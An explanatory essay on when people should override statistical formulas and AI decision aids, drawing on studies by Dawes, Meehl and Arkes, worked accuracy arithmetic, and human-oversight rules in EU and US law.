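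Experts often notice the right things and then combine them badly. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes a study by Einhorn (1972) in which pathologists rated biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then untreatable. The pathologists rated each slide on nine features and gave an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings were almost unrelated to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the nine feature ratings was modestly related to survival time.

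Dawes and colleagues also review studies that split experts' judgments into three parts: a simple weighted sum of the facts, random inconsistency, and consistent patterns that a weighted sum can't reproduce. Intuition about unusual combinations of facts should show up in the third part, but the studies consistently found that this part had no relation to accuracy.

Some formulas that beat experts still predicted poorly. In a study of parole in Pennsylvania, none of the interviewers' ratings predicted how prisoners behaved in the year after release, and the largest correlation was .06. A formula based on the type of offense, the number of convictions and violations of prison rules had a correlation of .22. The parole board followed the interviewer's final recommendation in 742 of 743 cases, so the board's review changed almost nothing.

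Nobody saw how the rejected prisoners would have behaved, and a defender of the interviewers could raise this objection, as in the loan office case. But the board released 85% of the prisoners, so the missing group was fairly small. Dawes and colleagues also reply that people who make such defenses need a new explanation for each study and offer no data.

### How far the old results apply

The formulas in these studies used a limited set of recorded facts, and researchers usually guarded against fitting them too closely to one sample, for example by testing them on new cases. Many current systems haven't been tested this way on the task they are used for. That parole tables predicted better than psychiatrists is no reason to defer to a chatbot that recommends one supplier over another, because running on a computer doesn't make the chatbot a validated formula.

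Medicine provides some exceptions even among the older studies. In one, a doctor who had examined critically ill patients and taken their histories predicted their outcomes better than the APACHE-II scoring system. Dawes and colleagues suspect that the doctor saw useful signs the system didn't have. They add that a later version, APACHE-III, predicted survival to hospital discharge better than doctors did. Such exceptions can therefore disappear when the system improves.

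The 64 roughly even studies also favor formulas less than they seem to. Grove and Meehl would count them in the formula's favor because formulas are cheaper. But an equally accurate expert and formula may make mistakes in different cases, and then some way of combining them could be more accurate than either alone. The simplest way is to show the expert the formula's answer and let her improve on it.

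### Letting experts improve on a rule

By 1993, researchers had tested letting experts overrule a formula in only a few settings, and Dawes and colleagues report that the experts did worse than the formula alone. In a study by Goldberg (1968), experts used personality test profiles to distinguish psychosis from neurosis. Goldberg gave them a simple rule that was right about 70% of the time, but their judgments were still less accurate than the rule.

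Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) designed a similar test about baseball. Participants took a quiz on the sport, then saw three players from each of 19 seasons, with their batting figures and their teams' positions in the standings. For each season, they tried to pick the player who had won the Most Valuable Player award. The researchers truthfully told them that choosing the player whose team had finished highest would usually be right. Dawes and colleagues give this rule's accuracy as 70%, while Sieck and Arkes put it at about 75%. It would have been right in 14 of the 19 seasons, or 74%.

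People who knew a lot about baseball and people who knew little both averaged fewer than 14. The knowledgeable group did worse, even though its members were more likely to remember some of the winners. They were also more confident and used the rule less. Overconfidence probably explains their lower average, but the researchers did not assign knowledge or confidence at random, so something else about keen baseball fans could have contributed.

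In another experiment by Arkes and colleagues, participants judged from three grades whether a student had made the honor roll. The rule was to say yes to anyone with at least two A's, and it was right 70% of the time. Most participants departed from the rule and did worse than if they had followed it. They departed from it more when they learned the result of each case. The rule fails in three cases out of ten, and users are tempted to try something else after each failure. Arkes and colleagues suggested that people who switch after a failure can't tell whether they have abandoned the best available strategy.

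Doctors behave much the same way when they can choose. Sieck and Arkes describe an accurate formula for predicting acute heart disease that emergency physicians had to use during a research program. When the program ended and use became voluntary, the physicians used it for 2.8% of patients. In a survey of American emergency physicians, 96% knew of the Ottawa Ankle Rule, a simple and effective guide to diagnosing ankle fractures, but only 31% said they used it always or most of the time.

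In experiments on prospective jurors' views, Sieck and Arkes tested whether reducing people's overconfidence would make them use a helpful formula more. Telling participants the correct answers did not reduce their overconfidence, and neither did a first version of feedback comparing their confidence with their accuracy. Participants who received a stronger version became less overconfident, relied more on the formula and made more accurate judgments, so overconfidence is at least part of the reason people ignore good advice.

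### How often must an override be right?

Suppose a system answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 900 right. A user overrides it in 100 cases, and the system was right in 80 of them. She turns 80 right answers into wrong ones and 20 wrong answers into right ones, so the number of correct answers is

900 − 80 + 20 = 840

Accuracy falls from 90% to 84%. On a yes-or-no task, if *w* is the share of overridden cases in which the system was wrong, *k* overrides change the number of correct answers by *k*(2*w* − 1). Overrides therefore help only if the system was wrong in more than half of the cases the user overrides.

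This user was good at spotting doubtful cases. The system was wrong in 20% of the cases she overrode, compared with about 9% of the others. Her doubts justified a second look or another test, but they didn't justify reversing the answer, because the system was still right in 80% of the cases she overrode.

When a task has more than two possible answers, a user who overrides a wrong answer may still choose another wrong one. Overrides then improve accuracy only if the user is right more often than the system in the overridden cases. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports 1,300 readings of ear images by clinicians who made a diagnosis, saw an AI system's recommendation and then gave a final answer. Their first diagnosis differed from the system's in 499 readings.

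| | First diagnosis differed from the AI's | Rejected the AI's answer | Right after rejecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otology professors | 76 | 26 | 11 (42%) |
| Senior residents | 187 | 30 | 14 (47%) |
| Junior residents | 236 | 48 | 8 (17%) |

The clinicians accepted the AI's answer in 395 disagreements, and it was right in 96% of these. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in 33. In the remaining 71, either the AI was right or both the AI and the clinicians were wrong. The rejections lowered accuracy if the AI was right in more than 33 of those 71, and raised it if the AI was right in fewer.

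These clinicians could also tell good advice from bad to some extent. The AI was right in at most 71 of the 104 cases (68%) where they rejected its advice, compared with 96% of those where they accepted it. The professors rejected its advice most often, in a third of their disagreements with it, but they were right no more often than the senior residents when they did. That comparison is rough because it rests on only 26 and 30 cases.

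The 50% rule, which allows an override only when the system is more likely wrong than right, treats both kinds of error as equally bad. Suppose the system reports that a patient does not have sepsis, but a nurse has reason to think there is a 20% chance it is wrong. If missing a case is nine times as harmful as treating a patient needlessly, treatment is justified whenever the chance of sepsis is above 10%, so she should override the system even though it is probably right. A hospital could therefore let any nurse add a precaution because of a doubt, but require much stronger evidence before she cancels one.

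### The broken leg

Meehl himself accepted that people should sometimes overrule a formula. In his example, a formula predicts that a professor will very probably go to the movies tonight, but someone then learns that the professor has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare, so any sensible person would overrule it.

An odds calculation like the one for sepsis alerts can show why this fact is such a good reason. If a system is right 90% of the time, the odds that it is wrong are 1 to 9. A new fact raises the chance of an error above one half only if the fact is more than nine times as common when the system is wrong as when it is right. For a system that is right 99% of the time, the fact must be more than 99 times as common.

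| How many times as common the fact is when the system is wrong | Chance that a 90% accurate system is wrong | Chance that a 99% accurate system is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18% | 2% |
| 9 | 50% | 8% |
| 99 | 92% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 91% |

A broken leg belongs in the bottom row because anyone can confirm it, it almost always keeps people at home, and the formula did not account for it. "This applicant seems unusually determined" belongs in the top row at best. The better the system, the stronger the reason for overriding it has to be, so an override that was sensible with last year's software may be a mistake with this year's.

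People see far more "broken legs", or rare facts that justify overruling a formula, than there are. One reason is that they notice a special fact about a case without asking how many other cases share it. Dawes encountered this problem when his psychology department at the University of Oregon wanted to screen out graduate applicants with low grades and test scores. Applied to past decisions, a cutoff would have removed 55% of the applicants the committee rejected and none of those it accepted.

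The following year, Dawes told his colleagues that they would see only the applicants above the cutoff. He secretly included any applicant below it who seemed to have a special strength not reflected in the numbers. His colleagues didn't notice, and they rated none of these applicants highly enough to have a chance of admission. For every weak applicant with a special strength, there was a stronger applicant with a similar one. The test shows that the committee would not have made exceptions for these applicants, but it doesn't show whether any of them would have been good students.

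Hindsight also leads people to see false exceptions. After a prediction fails, they can nearly always find something that explains the failure, and it then seems like something the formula should have included. Dawes and colleagues point out that people who work backward from an outcome to its causes don't see the many cases in which the same circumstances led to a different outcome. A parole officer who remembers one man who reoffended after falling out with his brother may come to see any prisoner's conflict with a brother as a warning sign.

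A good story about the individual is also more vivid than a statistic about the group. Sieck and Arkes imagine a diagnostic aid that is right 87% of the time and a doctor who is right 74% of the time. The doctor may accept both figures and still wonder whether this patient is one she would diagnose correctly and the aid would not. If the patient's history fits together well, she will believe he is, because of the illusion of validity.

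### Do people trust algorithms too little or too much?

The evidence that people follow machines uncritically seems to conflict with the evidence that they ignore useful formulas. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, help reconcile the two. In one of their six experiments, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, then guessed again after receiving the same advice of 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight. People who thought the advice came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way toward it on average, compared with 30% for those who thought it came from other people.

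Logg and colleagues call this preference *algorithm appreciation*. Researchers who study decisions had predicted the opposite for another of the experiments. But even the people who preferred the algorithm gave its advice less weight than it deserved. Someone who gets advice from one randomly chosen person should usually move their own estimate about halfway toward it, and this advice deserved more weight than that because it was the average of 415 people's guesses.

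People may prefer an algorithm to a stranger while trusting themselves more than either. Their preference for algorithmic advice weakened when they had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. It was also weaker among experts. National security professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

Seeing a mistake can also turn people against an algorithm. Logg and colleagues describe experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) in which people who had watched an algorithm make errors became less likely to choose it, even though it was still more accurate than they were. They were more forgiving of their own errors. People who had not seen the algorithm perform chose it more often than their own judgment. But in an earlier study by Dijkstra (1999), people still preferred a computer's advice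 after it had erred.

The rules may therefore need to discourage overrides by experienced users of a visibly imperfect system and encourage them among newcomers to a system with no known failures. Experience doesn't always have this effect, since the junior residents in the ear study also rejected the AI in a fifth of their disagreements with it and were usually wrong. A hospital would have to count its own overrides to know whether it has too many or too few.

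### Four rules for settling a disagreement

A written rule can set in advance what happens when the person and the system disagree. The earlier example of 1,000 yes-or-no cases lets us compare such rules. The person and the system disagree in 100 cases, and the system is right in 80 of them and the person in 20. In the 900 cases where they agree, both are right in 820 and both are wrong in 80.

Suppose a third party would settle 75 of the 100 disagreements correctly. Suppose also that 20 of the disagreements qualify for an override under the hospital's list of permitted reasons, and that the system is wrong in 15 of those 20.

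| Rule | Correct when they agree | Correct when they disagree | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system prevails | 820 | 80 | 90.0% |
| The person prevails | 820 | 20 | 84.0% |
| A third party decides | 820 | 75 | 89.5% |
| The person prevails only for a listed reason | 820 | 15 + 75 | 91.0% |

The figures for the third party and the list are invented, and different figures could change the order of the rules. If the system were wrong in only 8 of the 20 listed cases, the list would give 89.6%, and the hospital would do better to let the system prevail. No rule in the table can exceed 92%, because none corrects the 80 cases in which the person and the system make the same mistake. The illusion of validity is likely to be strongest in those cases.

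Letting the system prevail makes sense when someone has tested it on similar cases and it clearly outperforms its users. This rule is fast and consistent, but it gives the wrong answer in every "broken leg" case, where the person knows a decisive fact that the system lacks. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, a legal analysis of such conflicts in medicine, raises a similar worry that such a rule neglects the individual patient's context.

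*Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease* reports that several cardiologists and patients interviewed wanted health professionals to check the AI's results and overrule them when necessary. It also warns that professionals who are too confident in their own expertise may dismiss a correct system, which can be as dangerous as following a wrong one.

In another set of interviews, *Patients', clinicians' and developers' perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence*, clinicians described seeing disease in heart scans that AI had classed as normal or low-risk. They treated the patients based on their own reading, and one patient later had bypass surgery. When the two readings differed, clinicians questioned the AI's accuracy before their own, partly because the technology was new.

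These clinicians were adding a precaution. The sepsis example suggests that this is often right even when the system is probably correct. But clinicians are more likely to remember a patient whose disease they caught than the ones they sent for needless tests, so the interviews can't show how often overriding the AI was the better choice.

A third party helps only if they are right more often than the system in the disputed cases, which here means more than 80% of the time. The tie-breaking studies showed how much this depends on the people and the software. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* notes that a second physician brings expertise but takes time and can be subjective too. It also considers letting the patient decide, but objects that patients can't fairly judge between a doctor and a machine when they aren't equipped to assess either.

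Some decisions leave no time for a third party, such as when a Patriot crew has about a minute to decide whether to fire. A fixed policy at least lets commanders choose the grounds for an override in advance, when nobody is under attack. They can also test the policy in simulations, which they can't do with reasons a frightened officer thinks of in the moment. Such a policy might have helped the crew of the Vincennes, who rejected a correct identification. But a strict policy could also have stopped Stanislav Petrov from disbelieving a false warning, unless commanders had anticipated his reason.

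### Writing the list of reasons

A useful list would cover facts that the system did not have or could not use. For the deterioration alert, it might allow a nurse to override when:

- a repeat measurement contradicts the reading that set off the alert
- the data belong to another patient or are out of date
- the patient has a condition that the developers left out of their tests
- something has happened since the system last received data, such as a fall or a new drug

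"In my experience" and "this patient is different" would not count as reasons to overrule the system unless the nurse could say what was different. The loan officer who deferred to the system knew that it had data on too few applicants with irregular incomes, which would have been a listed reason to overrule it. But knowing this would not make his own judgment of those applicants accurate, so the bank might do better to send them to a specialist.

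Requiring a written reason might also make people think harder before overriding, but this is uncertain. In Koriat's experiments, writing reasons against an answer reduced overconfidence. Sieck and Arkes note that a later study of forecasting did not find this benefit, and that other attempts to repeat the result also failed. The more dependable advantage is that the hospital can count how often each written reason turns out to be correct.

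Suppose nurses have overridden the alert 20 times because of a repeat measurement, and the alert was wrong in 14 of those cases. That is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%. Because the interval extends below one half, overriding for this reason could still be doing slight harm. A hospital with few cases could pool them with those of other hospitals. Dawes and colleagues describe an analysis of 82 law schools in which adjusting a school's own admissions formula toward the average for all the schools generally improved its predictions of grades.

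Dawes and colleagues would go further and put the experts' reasons into the formula. If doctors think that a patient's general appearance matters, they can rate it for every patient, and researchers can then test whether the ratings improve the predictions. Doctors rarely receive such systematic feedback on their own judgments. People can also update a formula as conditions change, which answers the common complaint that formulas are rigid.

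This works well for facts that come up often. Broken legs are too rare for a formula to learn from, so a hospital would still need the list for them. If the same reason starts to appear every week, it is common enough to add to the system.

### Legal duties of human oversight

Many laws assume that a machine is safer when a person has the power to overrule it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents, 20 of which restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. The best known is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. With some exceptions, it gives people a right not to be subject to such decisions when they have legal or similarly significant effects. Canada requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system.

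A rule against "solely" automated decisions may require very little. The Pennsylvania parole board reviewed 743 recommendations and changed one. An official who confirmed a machine's recommendations at that rate could still claim to have made every decision.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. It does not specify when a person should override a system, so each organization has to choose its own grounds. An amending law of July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 14, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

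American law on medical software also relies on the user's ability to check the software's advice. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software. Even when this condition is met, they may still miss errors, because explanations often fail to help people tell good advice from bad.

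Green objects that policies like these rest on an untested assumption. He argues that most research shows people can't reliably do what the policies require. He also thinks the policies do harm by making faulty algorithms look acceptable and letting agencies and vendors blame errors on the officials who operate the algorithms. He would instead make an agency justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The agency could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved the justification.

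Human oversight sometimes works. In Cabitza and colleagues' study of knee scans, radiologists who saw the AI's advice with the image did better than either the AI or people alone. A law that banned oversight until someone had proved that it works in general would lose such gains. Green avoids this problem by asking for evidence about each use, and he does not want agencies to leave decisions to the algorithm alone.

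Oversight also has purposes besides accuracy. People who lose a benefit or a chance of parole may want someone to listen to their circumstances and answer for the decision. An official could do that even if she never improved the system's accuracy. But if most of her overrides are mistakes, some people will get a worse decision because she heard their case. An official who has no time to look at the case provides neither accuracy nor a hearing.

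Requiring proof before an agency adopts an algorithm can also do harm, because the existing human decisions may be worse. The Pennsylvania interviewers' ratings predicted almost nothing, and nobody had required proof that they worked. A fair test would compare the system alone, people alone, and people with the proposed power to override, all on the same past cases. In the example with 1,000 cases, the test would show that overrides lost 80 right answers and gained 20, a difference far too large to blame on chance.
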